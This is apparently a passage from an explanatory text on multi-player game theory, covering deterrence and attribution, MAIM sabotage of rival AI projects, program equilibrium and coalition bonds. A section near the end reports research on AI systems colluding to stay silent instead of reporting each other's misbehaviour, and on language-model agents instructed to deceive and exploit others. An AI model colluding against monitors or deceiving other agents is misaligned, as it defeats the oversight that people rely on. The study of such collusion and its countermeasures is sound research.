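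Suppose Iran then learns to detect the third of Israeli attacks it used to miss, but those attacks look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely than before to have come from Israel, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls below 75%, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. In the new equilibrium, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

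Another improvement can backfire even with a single attacker. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but find it in only some of its attacks. An attack that seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States hesitates to retaliate. In the model's numerical example, the attacker strikes at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

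Giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder option can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use that option when it is unsure.

Deterrence also improves if the defender can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, and all attackers then attack less. The best policy concentrates on the attackers most likely to change their behaviour, who may not be the most aggressive. It doesn't threaten more retaliation after every signal, and it can call for less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Baliga and colleagues do not model objections to severe threats, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

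### Leaving retaliation to others

A single defender will retaliate if it benefits from doing so. If several states would benefit, each may hope that another will take on the burden. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations like this, in which one volunteer can provide something that everyone wants. Diekmann (1993) gave punishing a norm violator as an example.

Suppose N players each gain U if at least one of them punishes an attacker, and anyone who punishes pays K, which is less than U. They choose at the same time. A player that punishes gets U − K for certain. If each of the others stays out with probability q, a player that stays out gets U unless all of them do, which is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same strategy, these two payoffs are equal, so

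q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

All N players stay out with probability q^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when K is a quarter of U. Its last column instead assumes that the players split a total benefit of 8K, so each player's share shrinks as the group grows.

| Players | Chance that a given player stays out | Chance that nobody punishes | Chance that nobody punishes if players divide a fixed benefit |
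|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% | 56% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 25% | 100% |

If each player's benefit stays fixed, adding players does limited damage to deterrence. As the group grows from two players towards infinity, the chance of punishment falls from 94% to 75%. An attack worth 1 is then unprofitable if the attacker loses at least 1.33 when punished, compared with 1.07 for two players. At any ratio of K to U, increasing the number of potential punishers from two to a very large number cuts the chance of punishment by less than half.

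Going from one potential punisher to two can do far more harm. A lone victim always punishes if K is less than U, but if K is 90% of U, two players both stay out 81% of the time. If the players share the benefit, the outcome is even worse, because eventually nobody gains enough from punishing to make it worthwhile.

Sharing the burden does not necessarily solve the problem. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a version in which many players can volunteer but only one has to act. The chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the number of players. In other versions that chance can fall, if each extra volunteer reduces the burden on the other volunteers steeply enough.

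The game also has N equilibria in which one player always punishes and the others never do. These avoid the risk that nobody acts, but Diekmann notes that players usually can't reach one without coordinating. Myatt and Wallace found in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* that the player who ends up punishing may not be the one who would lose least by doing so. An alliance can coordinate by naming who will respond to an attack. In a repeated game, the group can also reward whoever responds.

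### Three-person duels and three nuclear powers

When three parties are armed against one another, a fight between two of them changes the position of the third. Suppose three people shoot in turn until only one is alive. The weakest shoots first and hits a third of the time, the middle player shoots second and hits two thirds of the time, and the strongest shoots last and never misses.

The weakest player does best by missing on purpose. If it kills the strongest, the middle player fires at it next, and its chance of survival falls to one in seven. If it misses, the middle player fires at the strongest, who is the greater threat, and the strongest fires back if still alive. The weakest then gets the first shot at the survivor. With this strategy, the weakest survives 40% of the time, the middle player 38% and the strongest 22%. If the weakest aimed at the strongest instead, it would survive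 31% of the time.

In a duel with the weakest player, the strongest would survive 67% of the time, even shooting second. The middle player's presence also helps the weakest, which would have only a 33% chance of surviving against the strongest alone.

These figures assume that the two stronger players are determined to eliminate their rivals. If all three care only about survival and may hold fire forever, nobody shooting is also an equilibrium. An extra rival therefore gives a player a reason to let the others fight, but not necessarily to start a fight.

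Nuclear strategists face a related problem with the United States, Russia and China. During the Cold War, the two superpowers could treat roughly equal arsenals as a fair balance. New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China did not join the treaty and has been enlarging its smaller arsenal.

If all three states had 1,550 warheads, each would match either rival but would face 3,100 if the other two acted together. One state could build up to 3,100, but then each of the others would face 4,650. The three states can't each have at least as many warheads as the other two combined unless they all have none, because adding up the three requirements would make the total number of warheads at least twice itself.

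Some American strategists conclude that the United States needs more weapons because it may have to deter both rivals at once, or fight one while deterring the other. Others answer that a state needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, even if its rivals have more. They add that a build-up may only lead those rivals to build more.

The disagreement depends partly on how many weapons an attacker can find. Suppose each state has 900 warheads, and each attacking warhead destroys half a warhead on average. Then 450 survive if one rival attacks with everything, and none survive if both do. But if 300 of the 900 are on submarines that nobody can locate, those 300 survive however many states attack. They would deter both rivals if 150 were enough for each.

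A third power can also discourage a first strike. In the same example, a state that fires all 900 warheads at one rival has none left to deter the other, which still has 900. The two-way balance omits both this danger and that of a joint attack. Which danger matters more depends on whether the two rivals would cooperate, which cannot be determined from warhead counts.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

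In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for states that compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They expect that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that this threat could discourage the rival from trying.

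The sabotage could be covert interference with a training run, a cyberattack or a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say that activities such as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, should trigger it. They also want states to agree on escalation steps, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and let one another verify what they are building.

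Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state is about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to sabotage, so it would have little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push states away from the most dangerous methods. For example, if autonomous research would be worth 10 to a state and a slower, tolerated method 6, the state prefers the slower one once the chance of sabotage exceeds 40%. The threat has this effect only if the slower method keeps its value while other states race ahead.

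Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is mainly about the United States and China. They point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They also object that a project may be hard to observe, that destroyed facilities can be rebuilt, and that the threat of retaliation may deter the saboteur. Each of these problems becomes more complicated with more states.

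A larger group of rivals is more likely to catch a bid for dominance, but also more likely to attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose each rival independently detects and stops a real bid 60% of the time and wrongly sabotages ordinary work 5% of the time. Sabotage deters a bid only to the extent that making the bid raises the chance of being sabotaged.

| Rivals | Chance of sabotage after a bid | Chance of sabotage without a bid | Difference |
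|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 5.0% | 55.0 points |
| 3 | 93.6% | 14.3% | 79.3 points |
| 10 | 100.0% | 40.1% | 59.9 points |
| 20 | 100.0% | 64.2% | 35.8 points |

With these numbers, a second and a third rival strengthen deterrence, and further rivals weaken it. With twelve or more rivals, deterrence is weaker than with one. Rivals that relied on the same intelligence would make the same mistakes, so they would count as fewer rivals. The calculation also leaves out each rival's temptation to let another act.

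The strength of that temptation depends on how much a state would lose by carrying out sabotage. If a state regards a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, K may be tiny compared with U. If K is 1% of U, the chance that nobody acts in the volunteer's dilemma is at most 1%, however many states there are. But Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If such a threat raised K to 90% of U, two rivals who could not coordinate would usually both hold back.

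An agreement could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who acts. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, under which members would be willing to bomb a data centre outside the agreement. Such an agreement still requires a level of AI progress that members can detect and stop in time.

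Private developers make detection harder. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, counts at least a dozen laboratories building frontier models in the United States and several more in allied European countries. A foreign intelligence service has to watch all of them, and some spread their work over many sites. If each of twelve laboratories had an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

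The essay adds that chips and data centres may be poor guides to AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that cost much less to build than its American competitors. A state might miss a similar breakthrough, or see a rival stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing and mistake it for a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that inspections and communication under MAIM would reduce it. They add that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. As long as frontier development stays concentrated in such data centres, the number of places to watch would be manageable. This does not help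 with a laboratory that needs far less hardware. The MAIM proposal suggested that AI-assisted inspections could deal with less centralised development in the far future, but the guest essay objects that such tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

Having several states also changes the debate over attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer that fears sabotage will be deterred whether or not it could trace the saboteur. They are right about the original bid. Anonymity may even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur who can hide among several suspects has less reason to fear retaliation.

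Attribution still matters for what happens after the sabotage. If an American project fails and China has publicly threatened to sabotage it, China will be the obvious suspect. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, this gives other states cover to attack the project, perhaps while imitating China. The public warnings that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would make China's intentions clearer but could also strengthen that cover. The United States might then retaliate against the wrong state.

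A weaker state could gain from such a conflict in the same way as the weakest shot in the three-person duel. If the United States and China kept disabling each other's projects, a third developer could catch up. But waiting helps it only while the leaders hold each other back. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak domestic AI programme, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

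In an unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM writes that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between two states. With three states, theft narrows the gap only for the thief. If China stole the leading American model, Russia would face two states with superior AI instead of one.

States could also protect their data centres, which would make sabotage less likely to succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. If there were two states, each might accept this limit in exchange for the same restraint from the other, but with three, each would have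 to leave its data centres exposed to both rivals, including one that may have no comparable project to lose.

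## Agents that can read each other's programs

In repeated games and in deterrence, players judge one another by actions they may observe late, unclearly or not at all. When players act through software, one program can also read another's source code before either acts.

In a program game, players submit programs that act for them in an ordinary game. Each program receives the source code of all the others and then outputs an action. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "program" could also be the weights of an AI model or the bylaws of a company, provided that the other players can inspect it.

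Suppose the two developers who share a safety tool play for only one round. In the ordinary game, both keep their units and get 1. Now suppose each submits a program that contributes if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise keeps the unit. Both programs contribute, and each developer gets 1.5. A developer that submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program keeps its unit. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round and doesn't depend on the discount factor δ.

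Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for any number of players. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least its minmax payoff. Each program compares all the others with an agreed text. If one differs, the rest punish its owner. A hundred developers can use the same text as easily as two, and the comparison immediately shows whose program differs.

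Tennenholtz's theorem also needs no extra condition for three or more players, unlike the folk theorem for repeated games with credible threats. A program carries out a punishment even if this hurts its owner, who has already delegated the decision to it. In the earlier game where three players try to match letters, credible threats cannot push average payoffs below 1/4, but programs can hold everyone to 0.

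### Why exact copies are fragile

The weakness of these programs is that they compare text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that are identical except for a comment, a note in the code that has no effect on what the program does. The two programs defect against each other.

This problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of submitting a slightly different version. All the programs match 90% of the time in a pair, 60% in a group of ten and 0.6% in a group of a hundred. The developers could agree on a list of acceptable versions, but someone would have to judge each version in advance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that could determine, without such a list, whether an unfamiliar program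 was worth cooperating with.

### Running the other program

A program can choose its action by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this problem for two players. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the action it observes.

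When two such programs meet, their simulations form a chain that has a chance ε of ending at each step. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. Against a developer that always keeps its unit, the program contributes only with probability ε. This deters defection in the shared-tool game if ε is at most two thirds.

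That limit matches the earlier result that tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least one third. Cooper and colleagues describe the chain as a simulated repeated game in which 1 − ε takes the place of δ. The program also responds only to behaviour, so comments and differences in style don't affect its response.

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both of the others and cooperate only if both do. Each simulation may then start two more, and each of those may start another two. Let h be the probability that a program eventually halts. It halts immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations must halt, so

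h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is the probability that the programs halt. When ε is 0.1, this is about 11%.

With n players, each call starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) further calls on average. The programs are certain to halt only if this average is at most 1, so ε must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 1/2 for three players and 8/9 for ten. At this minimum, the programs are still certain to halt, but their average running time is infinite.

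A high ε also weakens punishment, because the program more often cooperates without checking what anyone else does. The table compares the two requirements in the shared-tool game, with the total benefit of each contribution fixed at 1.5.

| Players | ε needed for certain halting | ε needed to deter a player that always defects | Chance of halting if ε is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 | at most 0.67 | 100% |
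| 3 | at least 0.50 | at most 0.50 | 11% |
| 10 | at least 0.89 | at most 0.37 | 10% |
| 100 | at least 0.99 | at most 0.34 | 10% |

With three players, only an ε of exactly 1/2 meets both requirements, and with ten or a hundred no value does. If each contributor's own return instead stays at 0.75 as the group grows, a defector in a group of ten has much more to lose. Even rare punishment then deters it, and any ε between 0.89 and 0.96 works.

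### When a program can't tell who started it

A program can keep its simulations to a single chain by choosing one other player at random, simulating it and copying the result. The chain halts for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. The same calculation for the shared tool, with its total benefit fixed, gives a maximum ε of 0.06 for ten players and 0.005 for a hundred. The average chain has at least 15 simulations with ten players and at least 195 with a hundred, which is not many for a computer running simple programs.

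This works because everyone punishes in the same way, by no longer contributing. A program therefore responds correctly whether it simulates a defector or another punisher, even without identifying who defected first.

Sometimes the punishment has to target a particular player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

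If player 2 defects and nobody responds, it gets 11. A fine from player 1 reduces this to 8, which is still more than the 6 it gets by cooperating. If player 3 also responds by defecting, player 2 loses the 3 that player 3 would have given it and ends up with 5, so only the two punishments together deter it.

Suppose player 1's program simulates one of the other two players at random and finds that player 2 defects. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or its program may have simulated player 3 and responded to player 3's defection. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

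If player 2 always defects and player 3 always retaliates, player 1 finds a defection whichever of them it simulates. It fines each of them half of the time, so the fines cancel out on average and player 2 gets 8. Player 1 could simulate player 2 more often, but to deter player 2, player 2's chance of being simulated would have to exceed player 3's by at least two thirds. To deter player 3, player 3's chance would have to exceed player 2's by the same margin, so player 1 cannot deter both. Fining the player that it did not simulate also fails.

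### Giving every program the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues found a way for each program to simulate all the others and still halt. Every program receives the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. That count, T, is the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If T is 0, the program acts as it would in a first round. Otherwise it computes every program's actions in the earlier rounds by running all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence.

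For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 2. The program removes both and runs every player's program on the sequence that starts with 0.04 to get the actions for round one. It then runs them on the sequence that starts with 0.35 to get the actions for round two. It uses this history to choose its own action for round three. Every simulation belongs to an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process must end.

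In the three-player example, player 1 can now see that player 2 defected in round one and that player 3 didn't defect until round two, so it fines player 2. A program also can't tell how many rounds follow the current one, so it can't behave well only when another program is simulating it.

A program that uses private random numbers could still act differently in reality than in simulation. Cooper and colleagues therefore have each simulation report when a program has used private random numbers, instead of reporting its action, and the other programs can punish it for doing so.

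A folk theorem holds for these programs with any number of players. If ε is small enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff. Because the players all receive the same random numbers, they can also coordinate on a lottery between outcomes, which Tennenholtz's version does not include.

The method can be very slow. With ten programs and ε at 0.1, T is 9 on average, and at that value a single program sets off about 2.4 billion runs. Each further round has a 90% chance of happening and multiplies the number of runs by eleven, so the average running time is infinite. But when T is 9, only 90 of the runs are different. If the programs save each result and reuse it (memoization), the average running time is finite. It then grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, unless the rule for choosing actions is slow.

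### What separate random numbers cannot do

Players who don't trust one another may not agree on a source of random numbers. Each program can instead use its own random sequence and pass shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. The simulations still halt, but the programs may be in different rounds, so one may detect a defection that another misses.

In many games this does little harm. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each action changes everyone's payoffs by amounts that don't depend on what the others do. The shared-tool game and the example with fines are both of this kind. In the example with fines, player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and each of the others catches it with probability at least 1 − ε. The two punishments reduce its payoff by at least 6 × (1 − ε) on average, which outweighs the gain if ε is below 1/6.

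Separate sequences fail when a punishment works only if several players act together. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can defect and take 14, which leaves nothing for those who cooperate. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

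With shared random numbers, the other two pirates discover a defection in the same round and both hire lawyers. The defector gets 9 instead of 10, so it prefers to cooperate. With separate numbers, suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others catches this with probability at most 3/4, and because they do so independently, both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages

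9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75.

If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate averages about 10.66, so either way it does better than by cooperating.

Other simulation programs cannot solve this problem, even if they choose their rounds differently. To prove this, Cooper and colleagues take the latest round, t, that the first pirate's program reaches at least three quarters of the time. If the first pirate defects from round t onwards, another program can catch it only in a later round. Deterring it requires the second pirate to reach round t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But then deterring the second pirate requires the first to reach round t + 2 at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of t. The proof excludes programs that punish others by refusing to halt. Without shared random numbers, simulation therefore cannot achieve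 every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, although programs that check for exact copies of themselves can.

### Proofs about many programs

A program can try to prove what another program will do instead of running it. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act.

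Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate too, making the statement true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. They can do so even if their developers wrote them in different programming languages.

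The same steps work for more than two programs. Suppose each of a hundred programs contributes if it can prove that all the others will. Applying the steps to the statement "all hundred contribute" shows that they all do. Programs that use proofs therefore avoid the multiplying simulations and need no shared random numbers.

FairBot can search for proofs without limit, but a real program has to stop. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that two programs that search only for proofs below a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty to predict the result, around 95% expected the programs to defect.

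A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect seems more generous but does worse. By Löb's theorem, two copies of this program defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would make both defect. The same happens in a larger group if each member defects whenever it can prove that any other member will.

The main difficulty in a large group is that each program's cooperation depends on everyone else's. If one program keeps its unit, or its code is too complex for the others to prove anything about it, the whole group stops contributing. Under a more tolerant rule, each of ten programs would contribute if it could prove that at least eight of the other nine will. By the same argument, nine such programs contribute even if the tenth never does, so its owner can free-ride. Thresholds caused the same problem for tit-for-tat in groups.

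Proving what a program will do is also harder than simulating it. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run it. Searching every possible text for a proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can finish almost immediately by checking a standard proof first. This works only if the developers write programs similar enough for the same kind of proof to apply, which is harder to arrange among a hundred developers than between two.

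The two approaches can work together, at least in pairs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation program cooperates with the proof-based program of Critch and colleagues. But proofs do not determine which of several acceptable outcomes the programs should aim for. Barasz and colleagues left open how three programs would divide a prize that they get only if a majority agrees on the split.

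### Experiments with language models

Most AI agents today are language models, which can read code without formally proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model instead of proofs to interpret what the opponent's code will do.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. Models were given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings.

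In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Over ten stages, each agent rewrote its program after seeing its opponent's previous code, and the researchers repeated this process ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. The other two types exploited the honest agents, but only moderately.

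The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied more on how their opponents had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation in these experiments may therefore have come from repetition rather than from reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the agents that maximised their payoff always took over. The population could be any size, but its members met only in pairs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner warn that the results may not carry over to games with more players, where two agents could work together against a third.

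Duclaux and colleagues also study two players, but they treat cooperation between programs as a danger. Some safety schemes rely on one AI system to report another's misbehaviour. If each system is tempted to report but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means collusion. The experiments varied how much the programs knew about each other, since real agents may know only that they come from the same company or model family. More information led to more cooperation, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other.

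Adding a third system could make this kind of collusion harder. If each system stays silent only when it can prove that all the others will too, one system whose code the others cannot read is enough to make them all report. This protection is weaker if the systems can simulate one another, because a program with unreadable code may still be easy to run.

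## Bargaining, side payments and coalitions

A program that can read other programs' code can cooperate only if they do. Players who can't read each other's code can still change one another's incentives with contracts, for example by promising to pay a rival that cooperates. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, players will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

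### Paying a rival to cooperate

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, tested Coase's argument with a two-stage game. All players first simultaneously announce binding promises of payment that can depend on what everyone does. They then play an ordinary game and pay what they owe. Everyone knows the payoffs and sees the promises, which a court enforces and which cost nothing to write.

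Two players can fail even under these conditions. Suppose the second unit of effort that two developers put into their shared safety tool is worth only 0.65 to each of them, instead of 0.75. Each then gets 1.4 if both contribute. The other payoffs don't change. Each developer still gets 1 if neither contributes, and if only one contributes, that developer gets 0.75 and the other gets 1.75.

Each developer could promise the other 0.35 for contributing, which is what the other would gain by keeping its unit. Both would then be willing to contribute. But either developer can do better by changing its promise. It can cancel the other's payment by promising to return it, and offer slightly more than 0.25 for the other's contribution. The other then contributes, while the first developer keeps its own unit and ends up with almost 1.5. Both developers can do this, but mutual contribution produces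 only 2.8 in total, so no promises that lead both to contribute can give each as much as it could get by changing its promise. In a similar example from Jackson and Wilkie, the only equilibria are inefficient, and the players choose their promises at random.

The result depends on the exact payoffs. In the original shared-tool game, buying the other player's contribution also yields 1.5, but so does mutual contribution. Because these payoffs are equal, promises can sustain cooperation, but only barely.

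### Bonds that only a larger group can use

With three or more players, promises can sustain any outcome that is at least as good for every player as some equilibrium of the original game. In the shared-tool game, these outcomes include full contribution.

In this method, each developer posts a bond, a promise to pay if it departs from a plan. Suppose each promises to pay 10 to every other developer if it keeps its unit when all the others contribute, or contributes when at least one of them doesn't. If everyone posts this bond, everyone contributes. If one developer refuses to post it and keeps its unit, the bonds commit the others to keep theirs too, so refusing leaves it worse off.

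With two developers, the one that refuses can undo the other's bond for just a small bribe. It will receive 10 if the other contributes anyway, so it can promise to return the 10 and add the bribe. With three, a developer that breaks its bond owes 10 to each of the others, or 20 in total. The developer that refuses must refund all 20 but receives only 10, so it loses 10 for each developer it wins over, before any bribe. The loss per developer rises to 80 in a group of ten and 980 in a group of a hundred.

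Jackson and Wilkie point out that the third player need not have any moves in the game. Two developers could therefore use an outside party to hold their bonds. They could not rely on an outside party that might collude with either developer, because the colluding pair would receive the whole bond and could refund it at no cost.

In larger groups, the same problem arises when all the players but one form a coalition. The coalition receives everything the remaining player has promised to pay, so it can cancel that player's commitment as easily as a single rival can in a two-player game. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that if such coalitions can form, the results for large groups look much more like those for two players.

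Bonds also protect bad outcomes when there are three or more players. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B is an equilibrium without promises, but not with them, because either player can promise a payment that makes A the better choice for both. With three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game survives when promises are allowed, including ones that are bad for everyone. Side payments therefore make cooperation possible in a larger group but don't ensure that the group chooses it. The cooperation may also harm outsiders, since the same bonds would let three sellers agree to restrict supply.

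### Staying out of the agreement

A developer in Jackson and Wilkie's game can't escape the bonds, because the others make their own contributions depend on its participation. Many real contracts, though, let non-signatories benefit. In a later model of contract negotiations, the comparison between small and large groups reverses if players can decline to negotiate. Two players still reach efficient agreements, but with more than two, in some cases every equilibrium that meets the model's consistency requirement is inefficient.

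The shared tool, with each unit worth 0.75 to every developer, shows why. If one developer in a pair stays out, the other has nobody to contract with, so neither contributes and each gets 1 instead of 1.5. In a group of three, the remaining two still gain by contracting with each other. They get 1.5 each, and the one that stayed out gets 2.5, more than the 2.25 it would get if all three contributed.

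The incentive to stay out disappears if players don't fully control their own actions. For example, if several developers jointly owned a data centre, none could withhold its share of the computing power from an agreement among the owners.

States face this problem when they negotiate treaties, since no court can make them join or stay. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modelled self-enforcing environmental treaties, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members choose the policy that is best for them as a group, and if one leaves, the rest switch to the policy that is best for those who remain. Barrett found that such a treaty can have many members when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway, but has few when the gains from cooperation are large and many states share the problem.

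The shared-tool game has the same property. A coalition contributes only if it is large enough that each unit contributed returns more than 1 in total to its members. If it is larger than that minimum, any one member can leave and the others will still contribute. At the minimum, one departure ends the cooperation, so everyone stays. The table applies this to ten developers.

| Value of each unit to every developer | Gain to each if all ten contribute | Size of the stable coalition | Gain to each of its members |
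|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

All ten cooperate only in the last case, when it hardly matters.

The result is similar when players choose how much effort to make. Suppose each unit of a player's effort adds 1 to every player's payoff, and making q units subtracts q²/2 from the player's own payoff. A player on its own makes an effort of 1. In a coalition of k players, each makes an effort of k, because it counts the benefit to all the members. A member that leaves gains (k² − 1)/2 from making less effort, but loses 2(k − 1) in benefits, half because its own effort falls and half because each remaining member reduces its effort by one. The gain is larger than the loss whenever k is above 3.

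A coalition of more than three players is therefore never stable, however many players there are. With a hundred players, each gets 99.5 if they all act alone and 5,000 if they all cooperate. If three of them form a stable coalition, each member gets 101.5 and each outsider gets 105.5.

If the remaining members threatened to stop all effort when someone left, more players would stay, but the members would not want to carry out the threat. Denying outsiders some of the benefits is more promising. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those substances with states that did not join. If ten developers allowed only contributors to use their safety tool, a developer's payoff would fall from 7.5 to 1 if it left, so all ten would stay.

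Members of an AI agreement can use this method with benefits they can withhold from outsiders, such as safety tools, chips or market access. They can't withhold the lower risk that results when they slow dangerous development. A treaty that offers only this lower risk has the structure of Barrett's model, and a state that stays out of the treaty might also gain ground on its rivals.

### The commitment race

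Commitments can also help a player take a larger share. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at the same moment, they crash.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could face the same incentives. His argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to a threat it believes. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The agents would do better if both thought longer, but each fears the other will commit first.

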